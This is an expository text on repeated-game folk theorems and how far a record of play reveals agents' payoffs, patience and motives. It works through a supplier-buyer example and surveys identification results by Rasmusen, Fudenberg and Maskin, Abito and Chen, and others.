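A supplier with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a discount factor of 0.9 could follow any of the paths below if the buyer is equally patient and both expect mutual defection after any departure from the path.

| Supplier's conduct | What happens in each round | Average payoffs (supplier, buyer) | Smallest δ that sustains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 0.5 |
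| Generous | Heads: both cooperate. Tails: the supplier ships sound goods and the buyer withholds payment | 1.5, 4 | 0.8 |
| Exploitative | Heads: both cooperate. Tails: the supplier ships poor goods and the buyer pays | 4, 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Grudging | Both cooperate with probability 1/4 and otherwise both defect | 1.5, 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Uncooperative | Both defect | 1, 1 | 0 |

The supplier's objective is the same in every row, and only the path that both sides expect to follow differs. An observer who saw the generous supplier give away sound goods in half of all rounds might conclude that it cared about the buyer, while the exploitative supplier would look callous. Yet the two would swap conduct if they swapped expectations. An observer therefore can't infer how a supplier values the buyer's welfare from how well it treats the buyer without also knowing what the supplier expects in return.

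Selfishness does limit generosity. Suppose the generous supplier gives its goods away in a share s of rounds rather than half, and both sides cooperate in the rest. It then averages 3 − 3s per round, which exceeds its minmax payoff of 1 only if s is below two thirds. A selfish supplier with these payoffs would not give goods away more often than that indefinitely, because it could do better by shipping poor goods in every round. But this limit applies to the long-run average. *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games* (Rasmusen, 1992) shows that subgame perfection rules out virtually nothing an observer could see over a finite stretch of play.

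The punishments can also vary. At δ = 0.9, two rounds of mutual defection are enough to deter cheating on the fair path, so the fair supplier may be facing a buyer who forgives quickly or one who never forgives.

The folk theorem shows that selfish payoffs are enough to explain such conduct, but not that selfishness is the real motive. Aumann says that repeated games account for altruism, trust, loyalty and revenge in selfish terms, but adds that people need not be consciously self-interested. Biological or cultural evolution could have favoured norms that serve them well. Someone who follows such a norm may sincerely care about the partner, and the theorem is no reason to doubt it. The theorem also cannot be used to predict which of the five paths the players will follow, since all five are equilibria at δ = 0.9.

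### When both sides know the last round

All of this depends on there always being a later round in which to punish. If the supplier and the buyer both know that their hundredth deal will be the last, each will defect in it whatever has happened before. Neither then has a reason to cooperate in the ninety-ninth, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Rubinstein describes the threats in the second-to-last round as false, because the players will treat the last round as a single game regardless.

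The argument holds for any known, finite number of rounds. A supplier with δ = 0.9 may be honest forever if the trade has no fixed end, but by this argument it will ship poor goods from the first delivery if both sides know the trade will stop after a million rounds.

Cooperation unravels in only some finitely repeated games. It unravels in the prisoner's dilemma because mutual defection is the only one-shot equilibrium, so the players have nothing to threaten each other with in the last round. If the stage game has two equilibria, one better for both players than the other, they can agree to finish on the better one and switch to the worse one if either cheats. Fudenberg and Maskin cite work by Jean-Pierre Benoît and Vijay Krishna, and later work by Friedman, in which results similar to the folk theorem hold for such games. Even in the prisoner's dilemma, the unravelling argument requires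 each player to be certain of the other's objective, and a small doubt about it can restore cooperation.

When the argument does apply, the supplier's expectations about punishment no longer matter. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the supplier ships poor goods in every round, and none of the other four paths in the table remains an equilibrium.

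## What the full-dimensionality condition does

The two-player folk theorem relies on mutual minmaxing, which may be impossible with three or more players. Suppose a carrier joins the supplier and the buyer. The buyer and the carrier must act together to hold the supplier to its minmax payoff, and the actions this requires may be incompatible with those needed to hold either of them to its own. In that case, the group has to punish one player at a time, and the punishers need a separate reason to carry out the punishment.

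### How the theorem rewards punishers

Fudenberg and Maskin's theorem for three or more players provides this reason under an extra assumption, the full-dimensionality condition. This condition requires the set of feasible and individually rational payoffs to have as many dimensions as there are players. When it holds, each combination of payoffs in the set has a threshold below 1, and for every δ above that threshold, some subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the players exactly those payoffs on average.

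With three players, each payoff combination is a point in space, and the condition requires the set of these points to have volume, so they can't all lie in a single plane. From any point inside the set, we can then raise any one player's payoff a little without changing the others'.

The players' strategies have three phases:

- **Phase A.** Everyone follows the prescribed path.
- **Phase B.** If one player departs from the path, the others minmax it for a fixed number of rounds.
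- **Phase C.** Play then moves to a new path, which it follows from then on. The player that departed gets less than it did in phase A. Each of the others gets a small bonus on top of what it would have received had it been the one to depart.

If a player deviates during phase B or C, phase B starts again with that player as the target. The players ignore any round in which several of them deviate at once.

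Some invented numbers show how the phases fit together. Measure each firm's payoff from its minmax payoff, so that the minmax payoff is 0. The prescribed path gives each firm 2 a round, no firm can ever get more than 5 in a round, and a punisher gets −1 in each round of punishment. Phase B lasts five rounds. Phase C then pays the following amounts in every round:

| Firm that departed | Supplier gets | Buyer gets | Carrier gets |
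|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Buyer | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Carrier | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

A firm that departs gets at most 5 in that round and then nothing for five rounds. Even a firm earning only 1 a round in phase C would get 6 over the same six rounds by not departing, so a patient firm doesn't depart. The target of a punishment has no reason to resist either, because it is already making its best reply and resisting would only restart the five rounds.

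The punishers face the hardest choice. Suppose the buyer has to help punish the supplier for five rounds. If it helps, it gets a total of −3.5 over the first six rounds. If it refuses, it could get 5 at once, but it then becomes the target and gets nothing for the next five rounds. Helping therefore leaves it 8.5 behind after six rounds. From then on, it gets 1.5 a round if it helped and 1 if it refused, so an infinitely patient buyer would make up the loss in 17 more rounds. At δ = 0.96, helping is worth about 1.04 on average and refusing at most 0.98.

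If phase C paid every firm 1, the buyer would never recover its loss and would refuse to punish at any δ. The bonus therefore has to go to the punishers and not to their target. Any of the three firms might be the one to depart, so all three rows of the table have to be feasible, and full dimensionality guarantees that they are. Fudenberg and Maskin start from a point inside the set at which everyone gets less than on the prescribed path, then add the bonus for everyone except the player that departed. Because the set extends in every direction around that point, the resulting payoffs stay inside it if the bonus is small enough.

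The bonus can be tiny if the players are patient enough. In the example, a bonus of 0.5 requires a δ of about 0.955, and a bonus of 0.05 requires about 0.995.

Abreu, Dutta and Smith (1994), in *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games*, report a minor error in Fudenberg and Maskin's construction, which Peter Sorensen of MIT had pointed out to them. Fudenberg and Maskin assume that some feasible point gives everyone less than the prescribed path, which is false if the path's payoffs lie on the lower boundary of the feasible set. The theorem still holds, because it is enough that each player's own punishment gives that player a lower payoff than the path does.

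### Three players with one payoff between them

Fudenberg and Maskin also show that the theorem can fail without the condition. In their example, three players each choose one of two actions. All three get 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. The feasible payoffs form a line from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1), which has one dimension instead of three.

Each player's minmax payoff is 0, because the other two can prevent a match by choosing different actions. Yet no subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the players an average below 1/4, however patient they are. The folk theorem therefore fails here, since it would let patient players sustain any average above 0, such as 0.1.

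Some player can always get an expected payoff of at least 1/4 in the current round. Each of the three players picks at least one of the two actions with probability 1/2 or more, so at least two players must do this for the same action. If the remaining player chooses that action, the other two will both choose it with probability at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, so the remaining player expects at least 1/4.

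**No equilibrium can therefore average less than 1/4.** Let α be the lowest average payoff that any subgame-perfect equilibrium gives, or more exactly the limit that such payoffs approach from above. Take an equilibrium that pays α or very close to it. By the first step, some player could get at least 1/4 now. Whatever follows must itself be a subgame-perfect equilibrium, so the player gets at least α on average afterwards. Switching is thus worth at least (1 − δ)/4 + δα. In equilibrium the player does not gain by switching, so

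α ≥ (1 − δ)/4 + δα.

Subtracting δα from both sides and dividing by 1 − δ gives α ≥ 1/4.

The second step depends on all three players always getting the same payoff. The player who could gain by switching may differ between equilibria, but that player's payoff is always the equilibrium's payoff too. The others can't keep this player's payoff low without keeping their own equally low, and any later reward for punishing this player would also go to this player.

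The bound is exact. If everyone picks each action with probability 1/2, all three match a quarter of the time and no player can gain by deviating alone. This is a one-shot equilibrium, so by Friedman's result patient players can sustain any average above 1/4 by threatening to revert to it. Without discounting, players could sustain a lower average, such as 0.1, because Aumann and Shapley's theorem needs no condition on dimension. With discounting, an average of 0.1 is impossible even at δ = 0.999999.

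### What the condition means for an observer

Behaviour can fail to reveal an agent's payoffs even when the full-dimensionality condition holds. This is easy to miss because the condition sounds like those in linear algebra under which a system of equations has only one solution. The supplier and the buyer's original game satisfies the condition, since its feasible and individually rational payoffs fill a two-dimensional region. Yet a supplier with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 can be fair, generous or exploitative in equilibrium, and a hundred honest deals are consistent with selfishness, altruism and principle.

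We can check the condition from the payoff table alone, before anyone has moved. It depends on the payoffs of the whole group, so we can't determine whether it holds from one player's objective. A supplier's group could satisfy the condition and then stop satisfying it if the other members' payoffs changed, even though the supplier's own payoff function stayed the same. The folk theorem does not need the condition when there are only two players.

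Full dimensionality lets the group reward punishers, so a given set of objectives can produce a wider range of conduct, and that conduct reveals less about the objectives. The condition fails in the matching game, where no subgame-perfect equilibrium at any δ below 1 gives the three players an average payoff of 0.1. An observer who saw three players average 0.1 indefinitely could therefore conclude that either their payoffs differ from those in the example or they are not playing a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

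The same does not hold over a short stretch. At δ = 0.9, an equilibrium can begin with ten mismatches in a row if the players match perfectly afterwards and respond to any deviation by choosing randomly forever. Rasmusen uses the dimension condition to show that this freedom over finite stretches is general.

Even the long-run exclusion holds only when the players' payoffs coincide almost exactly. Suppose each player also gets 0.01 whenever it chooses the first action, whatever the others do. Payoffs now vary in three dimensions and each player's minmax payoff is only 0.01. The folk theorem applies again, so sufficiently patient players can sustain an average payoff of 0.1 each.

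But this depends on how patient the players are. Because their average payoffs can now differ by at most 0.01, the same two steps give a lower bound of 1/4 − 0.01/(1 − δ) on each player's equilibrium average. At δ = 0.9 the bound is 0.15, so an average of 0.1 is still impossible. At δ = 0.96 the bound is zero and excludes nothing. An observer who suspects small private interests therefore needs to know something about the players' patience to rule out an average of 0.1.

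If the supplier, the buyer and the carrier each cared about the other two exactly as much as about itself, all three would be maximizing the same total, and the condition would fail. But if they all gave each other's payoffs the same weight, at least 0 but less than 1, the feasible set would have as many dimensions as it does when they are selfish. So we can learn almost nothing about how much the players care about each other from whether the condition holds.

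The condition has the same function in a model where one player doesn't know the other's payoffs. In *Repeated games with incomplete information on one side*, Pęski (2008) studies two players, only one of whom knows which of two possible payoff functions that player has. He explains that his version of full dimensionality gives flexibility in choosing the payoffs that follow each history. The condition does not make the informed player reveal its payoff function, and the strategies Pęski considers need not reveal it fully.

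### Weaker conditions for the same theorem

The theorem needs less than full dimensionality. Every row in the table of phase C payoffs adds up to 4. If the three firms were dividing a fixed total of 4, the feasible set would be only two-dimensional, but it would still contain all three rows.

Abreu and colleagues replace full dimensionality with a condition they call non-equivalent utilities, which requires that no two players have payoff functions that differ only in scale and origin. Two players with equivalent payoffs rank all lotteries over outcomes the same way, so rewarding one also rewards the other.

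Here we use these changes of scale and origin to compare the actual objectives of two players in the same game, whereas in identification an observer uses them to compare two candidate objectives for one player.

The proof builds a separate punishment for each player. If no two players have equivalent payoffs and none is indifferent to everything, then for each pair there are two feasible payoff combinations that the two players rank in opposite ways. The proof collects these combinations from all the pairs into one list. For each player's punishment, it orders the list from that player's worst combination to its best and mixes the combinations with weights that decrease along the list. The same weights are used for every player, so each player does worse under its own punishment than under anyone else's. Moving slightly from the prescribed path toward these mixtures, with some extra weight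 on the punished player's worst feasible outcome, then gives payoffs that can replace the three rows of the table.

It is not enough that some players' interests differ. Abreu, Dutta and Smith's earlier *Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (1992) describes an example by Benoît and Krishna in which only two of the three players share a payoff. Each cell below lists player 1's payoff, then the payoff that players 2 and 3 both get.

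| Player 1's choice | 2 left, 3 left | 2 right, 3 left | 2 left, 3 right | 2 right, 3 right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 3, 3 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Middle | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

Every player's minmax payoff is 0, and the players could each get 1/4 by mixing outcomes. But player 1 must choose bottom to hold player 2 to 0, and middle to hold player 3 to 0.

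Suppose player 1 chooses top, middle and bottom with probabilities t, m and b. Going left gives player 2 a payoff of 1 if player 3 goes right and 3t + m if player 3 goes left. Going right gives player 3 a payoff of 1 if player 2 goes left and 2t + b if player 2 goes right. To keep both players below 1/2, player 1 would need 3t + m and 2t + b to each be less than 1/2, so their sum, 5t + m + b, would have to be less than 1. Since t + m + b = 1, 4t would then be negative, which is impossible. One of the two players can therefore always get at least 1/2 in the current round, and by the algebra from the matching game, no subgame-perfect equilibrium gives them less than 1/2.

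However, shared payoffs do not always restrict conduct. Suppose three players all get 1 if everyone works and 0 if anyone shirks. When all three shirk, no player can raise the payoff alone, so all three are held to their minmax payoff of 0 at the same time. Everyone working and everyone shirking are both one-shot equilibria, and the players can get any average payoff from 0 to 1, at any δ, by choosing between them with a suitably weighted public coin. The feasible payoffs and minmax payoffs are the same as in the matching game, but here an observer cannot exclude any average in that range.

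Abreu and colleagues prove that their condition is necessary when no two players can be held to their lowest attainable payoffs (usually their minmax payoffs) at once. When two players can be, the theorem requires only that players with equivalent payoffs can all be held to their lowest payoffs together, as in the working game.

Wen (1994), in *The 'Folk Theorem' for Repeated Games with Complete Information*, does without a condition on the players' interests by changing the minimum payoff instead. The ordinary minmax payoff assumes that only the player under punishment will try to improve its position. But anyone who shares its interests also has a reason to help. Wen's effective minmax payoff allows for this. Benoît and Krishna (1996), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, write it as

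min over action combinations a of [max over players k in i's group of (max over k's actions of player i's payoff)],

where player i's group contains i and everyone with equivalent payoffs. In other words, we look for the combination of actions that leaves player i worst off after the most helpful member of its group has switched to its best action.

The effective minmax payoff is 1/4 in the matching game, 1/2 for players 2 and 3 in Benoît and Krishna's example, and 0 in the working game. Wen shows that no subgame-perfect equilibrium gives a player less than their effective minmax payoff at any δ, and that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs that give everyone more. If no two players have equivalent payoffs, the effective and ordinary minmax payoffs are the same.

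A small game from Yoon (2003), in *The effective minimax value of asynchronously repeated games*, shows the calculation. Both players get the payoff in the cell:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 3 | 1 |
| Down | 2 | 0 |

The row player's ordinary minmax payoff is 1, because the column player can choose right and the row player's best reply is up. The row player's effective minmax payoff is 2. Starting from down and right, the row player could raise the payoff only to 1, but the column player could raise it to 2 by moving left. From every other starting point, one of them can reach 3. This is consistent with the theorem for two players, because the column player's ordinary minmax payoff is also 2 and both players always get the same amount, so neither could have averaged less than 2.

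Yoon also finds that the order of moves matters when interests coincide. If the two players take turns changing their actions, the effective minmax payoff rises to 3, the highest payoff in the game. An observer who knew the payoffs could then predict the players' long-run average payoff. Wen's *A Folk Theorem for Repeated Sequential Games* (2002) extends the effective minmax approach to games in which players move in sequence within each round.

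### Rank conditions on signals and on data

All these results assume that the players see each other's actions. Suppose instead that the buyer sees only whether each delivery arrives damaged. Poor packing by the supplier and rough handling by the carrier both raise the chance of damage. After many damaged deliveries, the buyer can tell that someone is probably at fault, but not whom to punish.

*The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) deals with this problem by placing rank conditions on the signals players see. An individual rank condition requires each of a player's actions to produce a pattern of signals that no mix of the player's other actions could reproduce. The others can then detect a departure statistically. A pairwise rank condition requires departures by two different players to produce different patterns, so the others can also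 tell who departed. If poor packing mostly led to loose parts and rough handling to dented boxes, the buyer could tell them apart by recording the kind of damage.

The theorem also uses full dimensionality. The rank conditions let the players work out whom to punish, and full dimensionality lets them punish that player and reward the others. Players can't learn from either condition why a player acted as it did. For example, a buyer who learns that the carrier handled the goods roughly still doesn't know the carrier's objective.

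A third kind of condition does concern objectives. It applies to an observer who has seen an agent act in several environments and wants to recover its rewards.

| Condition | What has to vary enough | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Full dimensionality | The players' payoffs, relative to one another | Rewarding punishers without rewarding their target |
| Rank conditions on signals | The signals that different actions produce | Detecting a departure and telling whose it was |
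| Rank conditions on data for recovering rewards | The environments in which the observer sees the agent act | Narrowing the rewards consistent with its behaviour |

Lee and Stewart's condition for recovering payoffs from a best-response correspondence is also used for identification. The buyer could confirm that full dimensionality holds and that its signals identify every departure, and still be unable to tell a selfish supplier from an altruistic one.

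## What a record of conduct can and cannot rule out

The usual folk theorem describes average payoffs over an endless game, which nobody ever observes. The buyer has only a list of actions from a hundred rounds. In his 1992 article on observable implications, Rasmusen therefore restates the theorem in terms of actions. If a game meets at least one of two conditions, any finite sequence of actions can be the start of a subgame-perfect equilibrium, as long as the players are patient enough.

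One condition is full dimensionality. The other, which Rasmusen calls the two-equilibrium condition, requires the repeated game to have an equilibrium in which the players repeat the same actions forever. For each player, there must also be another equilibrium of this kind that gives that player a lower payoff. The repeated prisoner's dilemma meets both conditions, since patient players can cooperate forever under grim trigger or defect forever.

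Full dimensionality implies the two-equilibrium condition, but not the reverse. In Rasmusen's example, several players each choose a number between 0 and 1. If they all choose the same number, each receives that amount. Otherwise, they all get nothing. The players' payoffs are always equal, so full dimensionality fails. But the two-equilibrium condition holds, because everyone choosing 0.8 and everyone choosing 0.3 are both equilibria, and all the players prefer the first.

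### Why any finite record can open an equilibrium

Suppose the players follow the record for all K rounds it covers and then play the better equilibrium forever. If someone departs from the record, everyone switches at once to the equilibrium that is worse for that player. These threats are credible because the players are in equilibrium whichever path they end up on.

Let v and y be a player's average payoffs in the better and worse equilibria, and let D be the difference between its highest and lowest possible payoffs in a single round. By leaving the record, the player gains at most D in each of the K rounds, but it loses v − y in every round after that. It therefore has no reason to leave if

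D(1 − δᴷ) ≤ δᴷ(v − y).

As δ approaches 1, the left side shrinks to zero and the right side approaches v − y, which is positive. A high enough δ below 1 therefore satisfies the condition whatever actions the record contains.

This inequality requires more patience than necessary. In the supplier's game, checking each possible deviation shows that δ = 0.99 is enough for any hundred-round record. Suppose the supplier has to ship sound goods without payment in all hundred rounds, after which both sides cooperate forever. At the start, this prospect is worth 3 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 1.10 on average, while refusing would bring 1. Two selfish players with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 could produce any of the 4¹⁰⁰ possible hundred-round records (roughly 1.6 × 10⁶⁰) in equilibrium.

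### A five-round example

Rasmusen illustrates the theorem with a prisoner's dilemma in which T = 8, R = 7, P = 0 and S = −2. The players, Row and Column, play five rounds with no obvious pattern and then cooperate forever. If either departs from this plan, both defect forever. The last column below gives the δ needed to keep the more tempted player from departing.

| Round | Row | Column | Payoffs (Row, Column) | Smallest δ |
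|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects | Defects | 0, 0 | No added requirement |
| 2 | Cooperates | Defects | −2, 8 | 0.21 (Row) |
| 3 | Defects | Cooperates | 8, −2 | 0.46 (Column) |
| 4 | Defects | Cooperates | 8, −2 | 0.20 (Column) |
| 5 | Cooperates | Defects | −2, 8 | 0.22 (Row) |
| 6 onwards | Cooperates | Cooperates | 7, 7 | 0.125 (both) |

Column's position in round three is the hardest, because it faces two bad rounds in a row. If it stays on the path, it gets −2, −2 and 8, followed by 7 in every later round. If it defects, it gets 0 now and 0 forever after. It therefore stays if

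−2 − 2δ + 8δ² + 7δ³/(1 − δ) ≥ 0.

Multiplying by 1 − δ reduces this to 10δ² − δ³ ≥ 2, which means that δ must be at least about 0.458.

In rounds three and four, Column accepts less than its minmax payoff of 0. The folk theorem allows this because its lower limit applies to averages over the whole game, though Rasmusen points out that a casual reader might think it impossible. As δ approaches 1, each player's average payoff on this path approaches 7, as it would if both had cooperated from the start. We can therefore infer very little from average payoffs about what the players did in any particular five rounds.

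Constant cooperation requires less patience than the erratic path (a δ of only 0.125 here), so an observer who knew the payoffs and the strategies would learn more about the players' patience from the erratic path.

### Starting from the record instead of the payoffs

Rasmusen starts with a payoff table and asks which records are possible. The buyer, by contrast, knows the record but not the supplier's payoffs. The theorem implies that for any record and any payoff table that meets one of the conditions, there is some δ below 1 at which the record could be the start of an equilibrium path. A buyer who knows nothing about δ therefore can't rule out any such table.

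This applies to bad conduct as well as good. The principled supplier with b = 2.5 gets 5.5 from an honest deal and only 5 from cheating a buyer who pays, but it can still ship poor goods in equilibrium. Its game with the selfish buyer satisfies full dimensionality, so if both are patient enough, some equilibrium begins with a hundred poor shipments. The supplier ships them because it expects the buyer to treat an early sound shipment as a breach and respond by withholding payment later.

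Few people would find this equilibrium plausible. Rasmusen thinks this makes the theorem useful, because anyone who explains conduct with a repeated game must argue for the chosen equilibrium as well as show that it exists. An observer who attributes good conduct to fear of punishment must do the same.

Each payoff table fits the record at some level of patience, but there may be no single level at which they all fit. Suppose mutual defection paid each side 2.9 instead of 1, perhaps because both had other trading partners to fall back on. At δ = 0.96, the two could still cooperate forever under grim trigger, but at δ = 0.9 they could not cooperate even once. Cheating would gain the supplier 2 immediately, which is worth 0.2 at a weight of 0.1. The supplier can get at most about 3.07 a round in future without pushing the buyer below 2.9, so it could lose at most 0.17 a round by cheating, which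 is worth 0.15 at a weight of 0.9. If the buyer knows that δ is 0.9 for both sides, a single honest, paid-for delivery is enough to rule out this table.

A selfish supplier also needs more patience to produce a longer record. At δ = 0.9, one that expects mutual cooperation afterwards would ship free goods for ten rounds but not eleven. Even if it expected the best future the buyer could accept, a payoff of 4⅓ a round, it would not agree in advance to fourteen rounds of this.

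The words "in advance" matter. Suppose instead that after each unpaid delivery, a public lottery gives a one-in-eighteen chance that permanent mutual cooperation begins. At δ = 0.9, continuing is worth 0.9 × (17/18 × 1 + 1/18 × 3) = 1 to the supplier, the same as refusing, so it is willing to continue however many unpaid rounds have gone before. A run of at least fourteen unpaid rounds then occurs nearly half the time, and a run of at least a hundred occurs about once in 290 times. A long run of free deliveries is therefore evidence against a selfish supplier with δ = 0.9, but does not rule one out.

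Even when many equilibria could have produced a record, the record can limit what happens next. If the supplier knew from the start that it would ship free goods for ten rounds, it must have expected at least 1/0.9¹⁰, or about 2.87, a round from then on. *Robust predictions in dynamic policy games* develops this kind of reasoning for governments that borrow. It characterizes every distribution of outcomes that is consistent with subgame-perfect equilibrium given the history so far, and uses the result to put an upper limit on the probability of a debt crisis.

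### Objectives that remain excluded at any level of patience

An endless record can rule out an objective at every δ, because no equilibrium gives a player less than its minmax payoff on average. A supplier that is certain to ship sound goods forever without payment can't be the selfish one, though it could be altruistic with w ≥ 1/4 or principled with b ≥ 1.

An endless record of honest, paid-for deliveries rules out only objectives under which an honest deal is worth less to the supplier than its minmax payoff. For example, sound goods might cost so much to make that the supplier would rather not trade.

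A finite record can exclude an objective at every δ if the buyer has no way to reward or punish the supplier. One example is a supplier that gets 1 for shipping sound goods and 0 for shipping poor ones, whatever it is paid. Its minmax payoff of 1 is also its maximum, so neither of Rasmusen's conditions holds. It would never ship poor goods in equilibrium, so one bad delivery rules out this objective. The principled supplier with b = 2.5 also prefers honesty in every round, but it cares about payment too, so the buyer can use payment to induce it to do almost anything for a while.

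The theorem also requires the future to stay important to the players. Rasmusen allows the players' impatience and the chance of the game ending to vary over time as long as both remain small. The theorem no longer applies if the chance of ending rises towards one, as a mortality rate might, even if the end never becomes certain. Honest deliveries from a supplier close to retirement are therefore harder to explain by the value of future trade.

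### How limited patience restores information

The range of possible payoffs narrows if the observer knows δ, or at least an upper limit on it. Abito and Chen illustrate this with a prisoner's dilemma in which T = 2, P = 0, S = −1, and the reward for mutual cooperation, α, is unknown but lies between 0.5 and 2.

They start from a general fact about subgame-perfect equilibrium, which is that no player can gain by deviating once and then returning to its strategy. Suppose both players cooperate in some round. A player that defected instead would gain 2 − α at once, but its later payoffs might be lower. Let Δ be the difference between its average payoff from the next round on if it cooperates and the average if it defects. Cooperation is then worthwhile only if

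(1 − δ)(α − 2) + δΔ ≥ 0.

The observer does not know Δ, because it depends partly on what would have happened after a defection that never occurred. Without further assumptions, the inequality therefore rules out nothing. But equilibrium payoffs must be feasible and no lower than the minmax payoff, which limits how large Δ can be.

The worst future a player can face is its minmax payoff, which is 0. The best is the highest feasible payoff that still leaves its partner with at least 0. To find this, draw the line from (−1, 2), where one player exploits the other, to (α, α), where both cooperate. The line reaches a partner's payoff of 0 at a height of 3α/(1 + α). So Δ can be at most 3α/(1 + α), and a player can cooperate with a cooperator only if

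(1 − δ)(2 − α) ≤ δ × 3α/(1 + α).

At δ = 0.5, the two weights are equal and cancel. Multiplying out gives α² + 2α − 2 ≥ 0, so α must be at least √3 − 1, or about 0.732. This is the lower end of Abito and Chen's identified set for players who always cooperate.

The bound loosens as δ rises because a more patient player gives more weight to later losses, so the same threat can outweigh the bigger temptation that comes with a smaller α. At δ = 0, the player gives the future no weight, and the inequality requires α to be at least 2, which no value in the range satisfies. At δ = 0.6, the lower bound falls to 0.5 and no longer excludes anything. If δ is also unknown, the observer can only narrow α and δ to a region of combinations, similar to the one for altruism and patience in the supplier's case.

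A player that cooperates while its partner defects gets −1 in that round when it could have had 0, so it must expect to make up the loss later. Abito and Chen show that no α below 2 makes this possible if δ is less than 1/3, so even one such round puts a lower bound on the player's patience when α is unknown. But if δ is 0.4 or more, the round adds nothing to what mutual cooperation already implies about α. Mutual defection rules out no value of α or δ, because defecting forever is always an equilibrium.

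### Why the bounds are wider than necessary

An identified set is sharp if it contains only objectives that could have produced the data. Abito and Chen acknowledge that theirs is not sharp. To get their bound, they assume that a player who cooperates can later receive the best payoff in the feasible and individually rational set. At δ = 0.5 and α = 0.732, this payoff is about 1.27, which would leave the partner with nothing. But the partner is cooperating in the same round and needs the same reward. The two payoffs can total at most 2α, or 1.46, so the players can't both get 1.27.

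If both players must be able to receive the reward at once, the one who gets less can expect at most α. The condition becomes (1 − δ)(2 − α) ≤ δα, which simplifies to α ≥ 2(1 − δ). Grim trigger achieves this bound exactly, so the bound gives the sharp set for players who always cooperate.

| δ | Lower bound on α from Abito and Chen's inequality | Sharp lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.54 | 1.60 |
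| 0.3 | 1.28 | 1.40 |
| 0.4 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 (excludes nothing) | 0.80 |
| 0.7 | Excludes nothing | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | Excludes nothing | 0.50 (excludes nothing) |

At δ = 0.5, the sharp set excludes a third of the original range, compared with about 15 per cent for Abito and Chen's set. When δ is above 0.75, even the sharp set excludes nothing.

The sharp bound is easy to find here because the game is simple. In general, finding it requires computing the full set of payoff combinations that equilibria can produce at the given δ, which Abito and Chen consider difficult or even infeasible in most applications. Their method needs only the extreme points of that set. They have since extended their approach to dynamic games, in which conditions can change from round to round. Their code, *Replication package for: A Partial Identification Framework for Dynamic Games*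 (2022), draws partly on software by Dilip Abreu, Benjamin Brooks and Yuliy Sannikov for games of this type.

In the 2015 draft of their paper, Abito and Chen apply the method to a more realistic problem. Two simulated firms repeatedly choose between a low and a high output, and small random shocks affect their profits. The observer sees their outputs and knows the demand for the product, the distribution of the shocks and the firms' patience, δ. It does not know their production cost, or whether the low output results from collusion or ordinary competition. The true cost is 0.5 per unit. Under one assumption about how the firms choose between equilibria, the bounds on cost are 0.36 to 0.56 at δ = 0.5 and 0.12 to 0.58 at δ = 0.6, so a modest increase in patience more than doubles the width of the range.

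At δ = 0.5, these bounds are still narrow enough to be informative. They imply that a competing firm would produce between 0.147 and 0.213, and a colluding firm between 0.11 and 0.16. The low output is 0.125, so the observer can rule out competition but not collusion. The exercise assumes unlimited data and no punishment harsher than reverting to competition. The draft notes that harsher punishments are possible, and allowing for them would widen the bounds.

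Random shocks can also make the frequencies of different outcomes informative. Szydłowski (2022), in *Empirical Framework for Two-Player Repeated Games with Random States*, studies games in which the players see each round's shocks but the observer does not. The observer can't tell from the sequence of actions alone what future the players expected, because suitably chosen shocks could explain any sequence. But an observer who knows how the shocks are distributed, and also knows δ, can find which payoffs would make each outcome occur as often as it does. This gives a sharp identified set, though only for equilibria in which the probabilities of the outcomes stay constant over time. Szydłowski computes a somewhat larger set because it is easier to find.

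He applies the method to the Wright Amendment, a law that restricted flights from one of Dallas's airports, and its effect on which routes Southwest and American served. A model that treats each period as a separate game overestimates how much the law discouraged entry, so ignoring the future can distort conclusions about policy as well as payoffs.

### Estimating the full set of payoffs from a sample

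So far the observer has known exactly how often each outcome occurs. Barbara and colleagues instead give the observer only a sample of one-round equilibrium play and ask how many observations it needs to recover every payoff table that fits. Each of the two players has n actions, the observer sees independent draws from their strategies, and all payoffs lie between −1 and 1. Because the observer aims to recover the full set and not a single best guess, it can narrow the set further if it later learns, for instance, that the game is symmetric.

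The method counts how often each player chose each action and returns all the payoff tables for which those frequencies would be an equilibrium. These tables satisfy a list of linear inequalities, so a computer can easily check whether a given table belongs to the set. The estimated set is accurate to within ε if every table in the true set differs by at most ε in each entry from some table in the estimated set, and vice versa.

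If the players are in exact equilibrium, no finite sample guarantees this accuracy in general, because it may miss a rare action that changes which payoffs fit. Barbara and colleagues therefore suppose that every action in use has at least some minimum probability π. If η is the acceptable probability of failure, the number of observations needed is then roughly proportional to

log(1/η)/log(1/(1 − π)) + (n + log(1/η))/ε².

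The first term is the number of rounds needed to see every action that the players use. If a supplier secretly ships poor goods at random in 1 per cent of rounds, there is about a 37 per cent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that a hundred rounds will contain no poor shipment. It takes about 300 rounds to bring that chance below 5 per cent. The second term is the number of rounds needed to estimate the frequencies accurately, and halving ε quadruples it. No method can do better in the worst case by more than constant and logarithmic factors.

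The problem also becomes manageable if the players are only approximately in equilibrium, so that each could gain up to some small amount κ by changing its strategy. Suppose a player has two actions and uses one of them either never or in 5 per cent of rounds. In exact equilibrium, these two cases imply very different payoffs. With κ = 0.2, the rare action's payoff could be anywhere from 2 lower to 0.2 higher than the other action's if the player never uses it, and from 2 lower to 0.21 higher if the player uses it in 5 per cent of rounds. These ranges are almost the same, so it matters little if the sample misses the rare action. The number of observations needed is roughly proportional to (n + log(1/η))/(ε²κ) when ε is small, so halving κ roughly doubles it.

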